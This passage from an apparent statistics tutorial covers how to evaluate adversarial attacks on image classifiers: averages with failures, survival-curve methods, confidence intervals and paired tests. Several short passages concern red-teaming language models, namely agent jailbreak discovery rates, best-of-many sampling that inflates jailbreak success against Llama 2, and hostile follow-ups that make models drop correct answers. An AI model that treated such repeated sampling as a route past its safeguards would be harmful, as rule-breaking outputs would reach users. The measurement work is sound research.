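In the formulas below, *N* is the number of attacked images, *S* the number of successes, *K* the cap and *T* the sum of the required counts over the successes. For attack X, *N* = 8, *S* = 6, *K* = 100 and *T* = 90.

| Average | Formula | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | *T* / *S* | 15 | 22.9 |
| Median, with failures as infinite | middle of all *N* counts | 10 | 8.5 |
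| Capped mean | (*T* + *K*(*N* − *S*)) / *N* | 36.25 | 32.5 |
| Mean over images both attacks fool | sum over those images / their number | 15 | 12.5 |
| Mean with failures at ten times the cap | (*T* + 10*K*(*N* − *S*)) / *N* | 261.25 | 145 |
| Total spent per success | (*T* + *K*(*N* − *S*)) / *S* | 48.3 | 37.1 |

All five alternatives correctly favour attack Y, but they answer different questions.

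**Median.** The median is roughly the number of pixels that is enough to fool the classifier on half of the attacked images. For attack X, the two middle counts are 8 and 12, so the median is 10. The exact counts for G and H don't matter as long as they are in the upper half, so raising the cap would not change the median. If an attack fools fewer than half of the images, we know only that its median exceeds the cap.

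The median is also insensitive to failures. If attack X had failed on image F too, its median would still be 10. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a method for tuning algorithm settings automatically, reports that tuning for the lowest median running time produced settings that ran out of time on a large share of the problems, though always less than half. Tuning for the lowest mean gave good results overall, with fairly competitive medians. Tuning an attack for the lowest median could similarly produce one that fails on the harder half of the images.

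Query counts are often strongly skewed because a few images need far more queries than the rest. Guo and colleagues consider the median more representative for this reason. In their targeted tests, the variant SimBA-DCT had the lower median, but basic SimBA had the lower mean (7,899 queries against 8,824). An attacker with one image would probably care more about the median, while one who pays for queries on a thousand images would care more about the mean.

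The **capped mean** is the average number of pixels altered per attacked image when the attacker always gives up at the cap. This average is exact, since attack X did alter 100 pixels on G and H before giving up. But it underestimates how many pixels must be altered for the attack to succeed.

The capped mean depends on the cap, so capped means are comparable only at the same cap. For attack X with a cap of 20, it is (30 + 3 × 20) / 8 = 11.25. A success on the last permitted pixel also adds the same amount to the mean as a failure.

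Readers can often calculate the capped mean themselves. If *F* is the fooling rate and *M* is the mean over successes,

capped mean = *F* × *M* + (1 − *F*) × *K*.

For attack X, this is 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 100 = 36.25. For the results from Wang and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 7,860 queries for OPT and 6,840 for SignOPT, which reverses the order of the two attacks.

**Mean over images both attacks fool.** Averaging only over A to F shows which attack needs fewer pixels on the same images, so neither attack's average rises because it alone fooled a hard image. But this leaves out G, where attack Y has its largest advantage. The set of images can also change when another attack joins the comparison. If a third attack fools only A and B, the averages become 2.5 pixels for X and 2 for Y, and they leave out the other six images.

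**Mean with a penalty for failures.** Researchers who compare problem-solving programs often count a run that hits the time limit as taking several times that limit. *ParamILS* defines this "penalized average runtime" for any factor of at least 1, and a factor of 1 gives the capped mean. A factor of 10 is common, and the resulting score is called PAR10.

With a factor of 10, the score mostly reflects the failure rate. Attack X's two failures contribute 250 of its 261.25 pixels. The choice of factor can also change which method wins, unless one method is both faster and more successful. Ideally, the factor would reflect how much a failure matters in practice, but an experimenter rarely knows this.

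*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) reports results for three factors to test whether the choice of factor matters. It compares three methods on 240 problems with a limit of 300 seconds. The paper doesn't include the last column below, which follows from its other figures.

| Method | Problems solved | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 10 | Mean over solved problems |
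|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOT | 89 | 196.0 s | 384.8 s | 1,894.8 s | 19.6 s |
| TCT | 175 | 96.4 s | 177.7 s | 827.7 s | 20.8 s |
| CL | 213 | 54.4 s | 88.2 s | 358.2 s | 23.3 s |

CL ranks first and TOT last under all three factors. The mean over solved problems would rank TOT above CL, even though TOT solved fewer than half as many problems as CL.

Penalised scores are also hard to compare between experiments. According to *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021), PAR10 scores vary too much from one set of problems to another to be comparable. Researchers therefore rescale them so that 0 means always choosing the best program for each problem and 1 means always using the single program that is best overall.

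### Total spent per success

Some attackers don't care which image fools the classifier. Someone who wants to get any one prohibited picture past a filter can give up on a difficult picture and try another. For this attacker, the relevant average is the total number of perturbations tried, including those in failed attacks, divided by the number of successes.

The formula follows from counting the expected failures. If each new image has a probability *F* of success, the attacker can expect (1 − *F*) / *F* failures before the first success. Each failure costs *K*, and the success itself costs *M* on average, so

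total per success = *M* + *K* × (1 − *F*) / *F*.

For attack X, this is 15 + 100 × (0.25 / 0.75) = 48.3. It equals the capped mean divided by the fooling rate, 36.25 / 0.75.

Researchers who benchmark optimisation algorithms have used this measure for years. *Study of the Fractal decomposition based metaheuristic on low-dimensional Black-Box optimization problems* (2022) lists several names for it, including "success performance", "expected running time" (ERT) and "average running time". *A practical guide to implementing zero-order-hold interplanetary trajectory legs* (2026) uses it to compare ways of computing spacecraft trajectories. The paper runs each method 128 times, adds up the evaluations from all the runs, and divides the total by the number of successful runs. The total includes both ordinary and gradient evaluations, weighted by how long each takes. The same weighting would work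 for forward and backward passes in an attack.

The benchmarking platform COCO also simulates individual attempts. It draws past runs at random, with replacement, until it draws a successful one, then adds up the function evaluations used in all the runs drawn (*COCO*, 2016). Repeating this hundreds of times gives a distribution of totals instead of one average. If no run has succeeded, the result is undefined because the drawing would never end.

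A companion paper on the platform, *COCO* (2016), notes that this is valid only if the different problems can stand in for random repetitions of one problem. For attacks, this holds when the attacker can freely replace one image with another. It doesn't hold for an attacker who has to fool the classifier on image H, because success on A doesn't help with H. The figure of 48.3 pixels per success would be too optimistic for this attacker, since attack X has not fooled the classifier on H at all.

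This measure also depends on the cap, and a lower cap is often better for the attacker. With a cap of 20, attack X's total per success falls from 48.3 to 90 / 5 = 18 pixels. The best cap is 3 pixels, at which the attack succeeds only on A and B but the total per success falls to 23 / 2 = 11.5 pixels. A report should therefore give the total per success at the cap the attacker would choose, or at several caps. The unit should be a resource the attacker uses up, such as queries, since altering pixels in an image file that is then abandoned takes almost no resources.

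### Why the capped mean is an area

The capped mean is closely related to the curve of fooling rate against budget. Let *u*(*k*) be the share of attacked images that the attack has not yet fooled after *k* changes. Then

capped mean = *u*(0) + *u*(1) + … + *u*(*K* − 1).

To see why, consider one image at a time. Image B has a count of 3, so it is still unfooled at three values of *k* (0, 1 and 2 changes). Image G is still unfooled at all 100 values from 0 to 99, and its entry in the capped mean is also 100. Each image's entry is therefore the number of values of *k* from 0 to *K* − 1 at which it is still unfooled. The average of these entries over the images equals the sum of the unfooled shares at those values of *k*.

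For attack X, the sum is:

| Changes so far, *k* | Number of values | Share not yet fooled | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 8/8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 3 to 4 | 2 | 6/8 | 1.5 |
| 5 to 7 | 3 | 5/8 | 1.875 |
| 8 to 11 | 4 | 4/8 | 2 |
| 12 to 59 | 48 | 3/8 | 18 |
| 60 to 99 | 40 | 2/8 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 36.25 |

The capped mean is thus the area above the fooling-rate curve, up to the cap. A reader with the full curve can compute it for any smaller cap by stopping the sum earlier. An attack whose curve is never below another's cannot have a higher capped mean at any cap. Its mean over successes can still be higher, as attack Y shows.

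A few hard images can strongly influence the result. About 77% of attack X's capped mean comes from the last two rows of the table, where only F, G and H remain.

In medicine, the same quantity is the restricted mean survival time, for example the average number of years that patients live during the first five years after treatment. Time is continuous, so an integral replaces the sum. *SurvAttack* (2024), which studies attacks on models that predict patients' survival, gives the unrestricted version, in which the mean lifetime is the integral of the survival function over all time. With censored data, researchers usually have to stop the integral at the end of the observations.

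Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, applied this to image classifiers. They treated a wrong answer under attack as a death and estimated the expected survival time as the area under the survival curve up to the last observed time. Deeper networks survived slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer to compute each answer, which also slowed the attack. This is a good reason to report queries or passes alongside seconds, because a classifier measured only in seconds would look more robust on a slower computer.

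*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses the area under the curve instead of the area above it. The paper tests how many attack plans, up to ten, it takes to get an AI agent to carry out a harmful task. Its "Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery" adds up the share of tasks on which the attack has succeeded after one plan, after two plans, and so on up to ten. A higher score means earlier success.

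Their formula gives 64.5 for attack X with up to 100 pixels. This is 0.75 more than the cap minus the capped mean, 100 − 36.25 = 63.75. The difference is the fooling rate, because their score gives one point for a success at the last step and none for a failure, while the capped mean treats the two cases alike.

### Clean errors entered at zero

The averages so far leave out images I and J, which the classifier got wrong before the attack. Entering them with a count of zero, as Cinà and colleagues do, lowers every average:

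| Average | A to H only | With I and J at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 15 | 11.25 |
| Median | 10 | 6.5 |
| Capped mean | 36.25 | 29 |

The capped mean over all inputs is the capped mean over correctly classified inputs multiplied by the clean accuracy, here 0.8 × 36.25 = 29. If a second classifier gets only half of its clean images right and the attack needs as many pixels on those, the capped mean over all inputs falls to 18.1. The attack then seems to need over a third fewer pixels, though only the clean accuracy has changed.

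Including the zeros makes sense for measuring how close a classifier is to making mistakes on a typical input. To measure an attack, it is better to exclude them and report the clean error separately. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) exclude the zeros when testing language models. They count the hostile follow-up messages it takes to make a model abandon a correct answer, and keep only conversations where its first answer was correct.

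The excluded images have to be those that the classifier under attack misclassifies before any perturbation. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses 1,000 images from each dataset, all of which Inception-v3 classified correctly, but attacks other networks. Its description of the attack assumes that the attacked network also classifies the original image correctly. If the researchers didn't check this separately, some of the untargeted successes may be images that the network already misclassified, with very low query counts.

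### SWITCH with and without the failures

Ma and colleagues show unusually clearly how failures affect an average, because they report it both with and without them. The main paper averages the queries over successful attacks only, and a supplement recalculates the averages with every failure counted as 10,000 queries, the cap.

Their attack, SWITCH, changes an image in the direction given by a substitute network's gradient. If that doesn't help, it tries the opposite direction and takes the better of the two. They compare it with NO SWITCH, which always follows the substitute's gradient, and SWITCH_RGF, which uses extra queries to estimate the real gradient when neither direction helps. RGF, an older attack, estimates the gradient at every step.

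The table shows targeted attacks on PyramidNet-272, a CIFAR-10 network, with an L2 limit of 1. The target was always the next class in the list of ten.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Capped mean | Median over successes | Median over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 100% | 1,795 | 1,795 | 1,632 | 1,632 |
| Bandits | 96.3% | 1,966 | 2,264 | 1,426 | 1,478 |
| Square Attack | 95.1% | 1,700 | 2,107 | 1,070 | 1,162 |
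| NO SWITCH | 14.8% | 180 | 8,545 | 46 | more than 10,000 |
| SWITCH | 71.4% | 1,245 | 3,752 | 296 | 1,042 |
| SWITCH_RGF | 100% | 1,146 | 1,146 | 894 | 894 |

By the mean over successes, NO SWITCH is by far the best attack in the table, and by the capped mean it is by far the worst. SWITCH needs 37% fewer queries than Bandits by the first measure and 66% more by the second. SWITCH_RGF, which succeeded on every image, has the same average either way. (The supplement's text says that the average is "low" when many attacks fail, but its tables show that it is high.)

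SWITCH does better on the median over all images than on the capped mean. It fools the classifier on half of the images within 1,042 queries, fewer than RGF, Bandits or Square Attack need, but then stops making progress on many of the others. An attacker limited to about 1,000 queries might well prefer SWITCH to those three, but one with 10,000 should not.

NO SWITCH can even be useful to an attacker who is free to move to another image. At the full cap, it uses about 8,545 / 0.148 = 57,700 queries per success, but half of its successes took no more than 46 queries. An attacker who gives up on each image after 46 queries therefore succeeds on at least 7.4% of the images and needs at most 46 / 0.074, or about 620, queries per success. This is fewer than the 1,146 that SWITCH_RGF uses at the full cap.

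The median can also be the same for attacks whose means differ widely. In untargeted L∞ attacks on another CIFAR-10 network, WRN-28, all three versions of SWITCH have a median of 3 queries over all images, but their capped means are 1,119 for NO SWITCH, 397 for SWITCH and 509 for SWITCH_RGF.

Even the ranking of attacks by capped mean can depend on how many queries each failure counts as. In targeted attacks on a DenseNet-121 trained on TinyImageNet, SWITCH had a success rate of 74.7% and a capped mean of 3,457 queries, while RGF had 87.5% and 4,512. Those means count each failure as 10,000 queries, the cap. If each failure counts as more than about 18,000, RGF has the lower mean. At 100,000, the means are roughly 26,200 for SWITCH and 15,800 for RGF.

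### Averaging over the images that the weakest attack fooled

In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) report the average number of queries over each attack's successes, and a second average over only the images on which NES, the weakest of the older attacks they tested, succeeded. They argue that the second average is fairer because a more successful attack may fool the classifier on difficult images just before reaching the query limit, which raises its ordinary average.

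The table compares the paper's attack with Bandits in two untargeted tests. The capped means are not in the paper but can be calculated from the success rates, the means and the caps.

| | Hardened CIFAR-10 network, cap 20,000 | Inception-v3 on ImageNet, cap 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, Bandits | 38.6% | 94.9% |
| Success rate, Moon and colleagues | 48.0% | 98.5% |
| Mean over successes | 1,877 and 1,261 (33% fewer) | 1,030 and 722 (30% fewer) |
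| Mean over images NES fooled | 520 and 247 (53% fewer) | 603 and 376 (38% fewer) |
| Capped mean | 13,000 and 11,000 (15% fewer) | 1,490 and 860 (42% fewer) |

Their attack wins by every measure, but its advantage on CIFAR-10 ranges from 15% to 53%. The 53% covers only the 29.5% of images that NES could fool, which are probably the easiest. The 15% comes from the capped mean, where failures account for about 10,400 of their attack's 11,000 queries. When an attack fails this often, the capped mean gives little information beyond the fooling rate, and a curve is more informative than either average.

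The second average is a fair way to compare attacks on the same images, but it covers only easy images and has other weaknesses. Replacing NES with a different weak attack would change everyone's results. An attack can also fail on an image that NES fooled, and the researchers must then decide what query count to enter. In the targeted ImageNet test, NES succeeded on 99.7% of the images and Bandits on only 92.3%, so NES was not the weakest attack. Bandits has the same average, 26,421 queries, over its own successes and over the images NES fooled, so its failures must be missing from both averages. Entering them at the cap of 100,000 would have raised the average to about 32,000.

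Attacks that involve chance introduce another bias. NES may have succeeded on some images by luck, and a second run would probably fail on a few of them. Choosing the images by its first run therefore favours that run over every other attack. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the images with a separate run that they leave out of the comparison.

### Unequal caps

If two attacks have different caps, the simplest solution is to compare them at the smaller one. Talokar and colleagues allowed their method ten plans per task but a rival method only five, so they also reported their method's results after five plans. For pixel or query counts, this means treating every count above the smaller cap as a failure.

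Averaging is harder when the cap varies between images under the same attack. This happens, for example, when each image gets an hour of computing time but the experimenter counts queries, or when a server crashes partway through. Suppose attack X stopped after 20 pixels on image G instead of 100. We then know only that G needs more than 20 pixels, while H still needs more than 100.

The simple fixes all have drawbacks. Entering G at 20 pixels gives a mean of (90 + 20 + 100) / 8 = 26.25, and dropping G gives (90 + 100) / 7 = 27.1. Both are well below 36.25, the capped mean from the complete run. Lowering the cap to 20 for all images is fair but discards the result for F.

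The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, includes each image for as long as the attack was running on it. The unfooled share of images starts at 100%. At each count where the attack succeeds, the method multiplies this share by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of images fooled at that count and *n* is the number still under attack just before it.

| Pixels | Still under attack | Fooled now | Multiply by | Share not yet fooled |
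|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 50% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 37.5% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 18.75% |

Only F and H are still under attack at 60 pixels, because the run on G stopped at 20. The estimated fooling rate at 100 pixels is 81.25%, and the area above the estimated curve gives a capped mean of 33.75. This is below 36.25, but much closer to it than 26.25 or 27.1.

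The method assumes that runs stop early for reasons unrelated to how hard the images are to attack. In the example, it treats G as though it had the same chance as F and H of being fooled at 60 pixels. If the experimenter stops runs that look hopeless, the remaining images are easier than the ones removed, and the estimated fooling rate will be too high. A time limit can cause the same bias if harder images also take longer to process.

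The Kaplan–Meier estimate is also wrong when an attack has nothing left to change. If an attack has altered all 30 frames of a video clip without success, it has no more frames to alter. The clip should stay in the calculation as a permanent failure, but Kaplan–Meier would treat it as a clip on which the attack might have succeeded by altering more frames.

When every image has the same cap and every run ends in success or at the cap, the Kaplan–Meier curve is identical to the ordinary one. Talokar and colleagues call their curves Kaplan–Meier curves, but they could have just counted the successes because every task had the same limit.

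Researchers can also model how the risk of failure depends on features of the input or the attack. Li and colleagues did this for nine language models, using conversations with up to eight follow-up messages. The widely used Cox model assumes that each feature multiplies the risk by the same factor at every step. This assumption failed for several of their main features, which measured how sharply the conversation changed topic. Models that instead let features stretch or shrink the time to failure had about half the prediction error (0.18 against 0.34). Researchers should therefore check the assumption before summarising an attack's advantage with a single risk ratio from a Cox model.

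### What to report

A report of an adaptive-budget attack should give the fooling rate at the cap, the cap itself, the capped mean and the median over all attacked inputs, together with the curve of fooling rate against budget. For the two constructed attacks, the numbers are:

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 100 pixels | 100 pixels |
| Fooling rate at the cap, among images classified correctly before the attack | 6/8 = 75% | 7/8 = 87.5% |
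| Capped mean | 36.25 pixels | 32.5 pixels |
| Median | 10 pixels | 8.5 pixels |

If the attacker can move freely between inputs, the table should also give the total number of perturbations tried, including those on failed inputs, divided by the number of successes. The mean over successes is acceptable as an extra if the report labels it clearly and gives the fooling rate and the cap beside it, since readers can then calculate the capped mean. Publishing the count for every input, with failures marked as "more than the cap", lets readers calculate any of these averages.

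## Testing whether one attack is better than another

Attack Y fooled the classifier on seven of the eight images and attack X on six. The difference is a single image, G, and a different set of eight images might have reversed the order. Before concluding that one attack is better, an experimenter has to estimate how much each number could vary by chance and check that both attacks were tested under the same conditions.

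### How precise a fooling rate is

Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 75 of 100 images. Another sample of 100 images would probably give a slightly different rate, so 75% is an estimate of the true rate. The true rate is the rate over all the images the sample could have contained. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments.

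The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* inputs is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 75 successes on 100 inputs, it runs from 66.5% to 83.5%. For attack X's 6 successes on 8 inputs, it runs from 45% to 105%, although a rate can't exceed 100%. For an attack that never succeeded, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the rate were known exactly.

The Wilson interval avoids these problems. It contains every possible true rate *r* for which the measured rate is within 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) of *r*. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

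(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 75 of 100, this gives 65.7% to 82.5%. For 6 of 8, it gives 41% to 93%, so we learn very little about attack X's true fooling rate from the eight images.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with known success rates. They studied language model evaluations, but the calculation is the same for any yes-or-no outcome. With 100 inputs, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer inputs. They recommend the Wilson interval, which the free SciPy library can compute, or a similar Bayesian one.

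An attack that fails on all 100 test images may still succeed on others. If its true fooling rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no success in 100 images would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 3% is an approximate upper bound on the rate. For *n* images the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so failing on all of 30 images only shows that the rate is probably below 10%.

### The bootstrap for a capped mean or median

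Required counts are often very uneven, and no simple formula describes how their averages vary. The bootstrap estimates the variation by drawing new samples from the measured results. For the capped mean, in which each failure counts as the cap, it works as follows:

1. List the result for every attacked image. For attack X, the list is 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 60, 100 and 100.
2. Draw eight results from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
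3. Calculate the mean of the eight drawn results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the 10,000 means, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Attack X's capped mean is 36.25 pixels, with a bootstrap interval from about 11 to 66. The interval is wide mainly because F, G and H appear more often in some bootstrap samples than in others.

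For the median, the failures stay in the list as "more than 100". About 11% of the samples contain four or more failures, so their medians are either above the cap or undetermined. The interval therefore runs from about 3 pixels to "more than 100", although the median is 10.

Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow for small samples, so even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty. The bootstrap only resamples images already in the list, so it can't draw one that is harder or easier than all of them.

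### When several inputs come from one person

These methods assume that the inputs are independent. Gait recordings usually aren't, because a test set contains several videos of each person. If one person has an unusual walk that the classifier recognises easily, an attack may fail on all of that person's videos.

In the extreme case, an attack tested on ten videos of each of ten people fools the classifier on every video of seven people and on no video of the other three. The fooling rate is 70 of 100, for which the Wilson interval is 60% to 78%. But the experiment has produced only ten independent results, and the interval for 7 of 10 is 40% to 89%.

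Real data usually lie between this case and full independence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error, which measures how much a rate typically varies between samples. The formula adds a term for every pair of results from the same group:

SE² (grouped) = SE² (ungrouped) + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are two results from one group, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *s̄* is the overall rate. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If results within a group tend to be alike, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. In the example, the standard error rises from 4.6 to 14.5 percentage points, a factor of √10, because each person's ten videos all have the same result.

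Only step 2 of the bootstrap changes. The experimenter draws people instead of videos and includes all the videos of each person drawn. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) resampled speakers this way 1,000 times, and *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) resampled its 67 participants. The sample size that matters is then the number of people, so a thousand videos of ten walkers are still a small sample. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the formula for grouped data gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few results.

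### Comparing two attacks on the same inputs

Suppose an experimenter runs attacks X and Y on 100 new images, all of which the classifier labels correctly before the attack.

| | Y succeeds | Y fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X succeeds | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| X fails | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The fooling rates are 65% and 75%. A test that treats them as results from two separate sets of 100 images gives a *p*-value of about 0.12. This means that if the attacks were equally good, a difference of at least ten points would occur about 12% of the time.

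But both attacks were tested on the same images. On 80 of them, the attacks had the same outcome, so those images don't help show which is better. If the attacks were equally good, each of the other 20 images would be as likely to favour X as Y. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would then be 4.1%. This is the *p*-value from the exact McNemar test, which is the right test for these data.

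Pairing also narrows the interval for the difference. The textbook formulas give the ten-point difference an interval of 1.5 to 18.5 points with pairing and −2.6 to 22.6 points without it. Reporting the paired interval is more useful than reporting *p* alone, because it shows that Y's advantage could be negligible or very large. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, also prefer intervals to significance tests.

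Two fooling rates aren't enough to run a paired test. With rates of 65% and 75% on 100 shared images, the attacks could have had different outcomes on as few as 10 images or as many as 60, so the McNemar *p*-value could be anywhere from 0.002 to about 0.25. If a paper publishes each attack's outcome on every image, others can run the test.

The comparison of GreedyFool with PGD₀ on 5,000 ImageNet images has this problem. With a budget of ten pixels, GreedyFool's fooling rate was 29.60% and PGD₀'s was 28.26%. An unpaired test gives a *p*-value of about 0.14, so this lead could be due to chance, though a paired test might show otherwise. GreedyFool's leads at the other four budgets are too large to be due to chance.

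### Comparing required counts

Required counts can reveal a difference that fooling rates miss. Among images A to H, G was the only one on which one attack (Y) succeeded and the other (X) failed, and one image is too little evidence that Y is better. But Y needed fewer pixels than X on six images (B to G) and never needed more. If the attacks were equally good, the chance of all six favouring the same attack would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. This calculation is called a sign test. It can include G, because Y's count of 85 is certainly lower than X's "more than 100", but not H, where both attacks failed.

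The experimenter can estimate the size of the advantage by bootstrapping the difference in capped means, using the same resampled images for both attacks. Attack Y's capped mean is 3.75 pixels lower than X's, with an interval of about 0.6 to 7.8. X's own interval of 11 to 66 pixels is much wider because it includes the variation between easy and hard images, most of which cancels out in the difference. With only eight images, the exact limits are unreliable.

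Like the Wilson interval, the McNemar and sign tests assume that inputs are independent, so they can be unreliable when several inputs come from the same person. The experimenter should instead resample whole people and calculate the difference between the attacks on each sample. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* compared its models this way, with 20,000 samples.

### Random restarts

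Many attacks start from a random point, so a second run can succeed where the first failed. If one run has probability *p* of fooling the classifier on an image, at least one of *K* independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

How much restarts raise the fooling rate depends on whether an attack succeeds on the same images each time. Suppose two attacks each have a fooling rate of 20% in a single run. One always succeeds on the same fifth of the images, so ten runs still give 20%. The other has an independent 20% chance on every image in each run, so ten runs give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Estimating a ten-run rate therefore requires results from repeated runs.

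*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison of two jailbreaks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method generated 392 answers to each forbidden request, using 49 settings of the language model and eight answers per setting, and selected the most promising one. The second generated a single answer. If each answer had only a 1% chance of breaking the rules, 392 independent answers would include at least one violation 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

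Their own experiment shows how often repetition can succeed without any attack. They sent 160 unaltered forbidden requests to the language model Llama 2 and generated 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer broke the rules. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 attempts, while a single answer to the unaltered requests broke the rules 31% of the time. The two studies used different programs to judge the answers, so the five-point gap is approximate. Still, most of the jailbreak's apparent success could have come from trying about 50 times.

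Reporting the best of several runs is legitimate if the attacker could also run the attack several times, but the queries from every run, including failed ones, must be counted. Ten runs of 1,000 queries use up to 10,000 queries. Altered pixels are not added across runs, because the attacker uses only one of the resulting images, so the number required is the lowest count among the successful runs.

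If five runs of an attack on the same images have fooling rates of 58%, 61%, 61%, 64% and 66%, reporting only the 66% makes the attack look better than it typically is. A report should give the number of runs, the mean rate (62%) and the range (58% to 66%). If it also gives the share of images on which at least one run fooled the classifier, it should label this as a five-run result, because it uses the best run for each image rather than the best run overall.

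Ferrer and colleagues recommend combining both sources of chance by bootstrapping the test inputs separately for each run and pooling the results into one interval. They also point out that giving two methods the same random seed, the number that starts the random generator, doesn't ensure that chance affects them equally. Resampling the test images shows only how precisely the experimenter has measured the fooling rate of one universal perturbation. To evaluate the method that produced it, the experimenter has to build several perturbations.

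### What has to match between two published results

Confidence intervals account for chance but not for differences in how two papers ran their experiments. Before comparing published figures, a reader should check these conditions:

| Condition | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Model | The same trained classifier, including any defence |
| Test inputs | The same inputs, or random samples from the same collection chosen in the same way |
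| Success rule | Targeted or untargeted, and the same definition and denominator |
| Unit | For example, pixels or colour channels, and queries or steps |
| Cap | The same limits on the size of the change and on the effort |
| Access | The same knowledge of the classifier, its outputs and its training data |
| Computing effort | The same number of passes, including restarts and any preparation |

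Even a change of classifier can account for a large gap between two attacks. In the results that Mahmood and Rathbun collected, the Square attack needed an average of 73 queries on ResNet50, and the TREMBA attack needed 27 on the smaller network ResNet34. Both always succeeded, under the same L∞ limit. Square's average was 2.7 times TREMBA's, but Square also needed 2.7 times as many queries on Inception v3 (197) as on ResNet50. The gap between the attacks could therefore come partly or entirely from the networks.

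The choice of images also affects how many queries an attack needs. Zheng and colleagues ran 59 black-box attacks in a common setup and found that images far from the boundary between two labels take more queries to attack. A paper that tests more of these images will report higher query counts for the same attack.

Attackers' access can differ even when two papers describe their attacks in the same way. Mahmood and Rathbun note that one attack using a substitute classifier requires all the original training data, while another works without any. A higher fooling rate for the first wouldn't make it the better choice for an attacker who has no data.

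The same success rule can also produce different errors. When a person or a program has to judge success, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes recognised) × *α* + (share of failures mistaken for successes) × (1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems. For image classifiers, this matters when people decide whether an altered image still shows the original object.

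Two attacks can sometimes be compared even when their test conditions differ. If attack Y has a higher fooling rate with 50 pixels than attack X has with 100, and everything else matches, then Y is better at 100 pixels too, because it can leave the other 50 unused. If the difference in conditions favours the attack with the better result, the only way to compare them is to run both under the same conditions.

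### AttackBench

*AttackBench* compared 20 gradient-based attacks. It tested 102 implementations of them, because several software libraries contain their own versions of the same attack. It ran these on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. All attacks were untargeted and had the same limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image.

Its score compares each attack with the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. Suppose attack V fools a classifier on three images with 4, 10 and 30 pixels, and attack W does so with 6, 5 and 40. The best known counts are 4, 5 and 30. The best known attack has fooled the classifier on all three images by 30 pixels, so the score treats any higher count as 30. The areas under the accuracy curves are then:

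- Best known: (4 + 5 + 30) / 3 = 13
- Attack V: (4 + 10 + 30) / 3 = 14.7
- Attack W: (6 + 5 + 30) / 3 = 13.7

V scores (30 − 14.7) / (30 − 13) = 90%, and W scores 96%. W scores higher even though its mean count is higher (17 pixels against 14.7), because its excess beyond 30 pixels on the third image does not lower its score. The benchmark averages these scores over the networks. A new attack that finds smaller changes can lower the scores of all the others, so scores from different dates may not be comparable.

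No attack reached an average score of 100% under any of the four size measures. The top scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 92.9% under L2 to 98.4% under L0. Even the leading attack sometimes missed a smaller change that another attack found, which is a good reason to test a classifier with several attacks.

*AttackBench* found that the choice of software often mattered more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet under L2, the attack APGD scored 95.9% in a library called AdvLib and 36.2% in its original code. Under L∞, the scores were 97% and 39.1%. The two versions used different measures of error by default. *AttackBench* also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. A new attack that outperforms APGD may therefore have outperformed only a poor version of it, so papers should name the library and settings they used.

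An average over networks can hide large differences. PGD₀ averaged 66.7% under L0 on CIFAR-10, but its scores ranged from 42.6% on one network to 91% on another. Attacks with similar scores can also differ in speed. Under L1 on ImageNet, APGD scored 98% and PDPGD 97.3%, but APGD took about three times as long.

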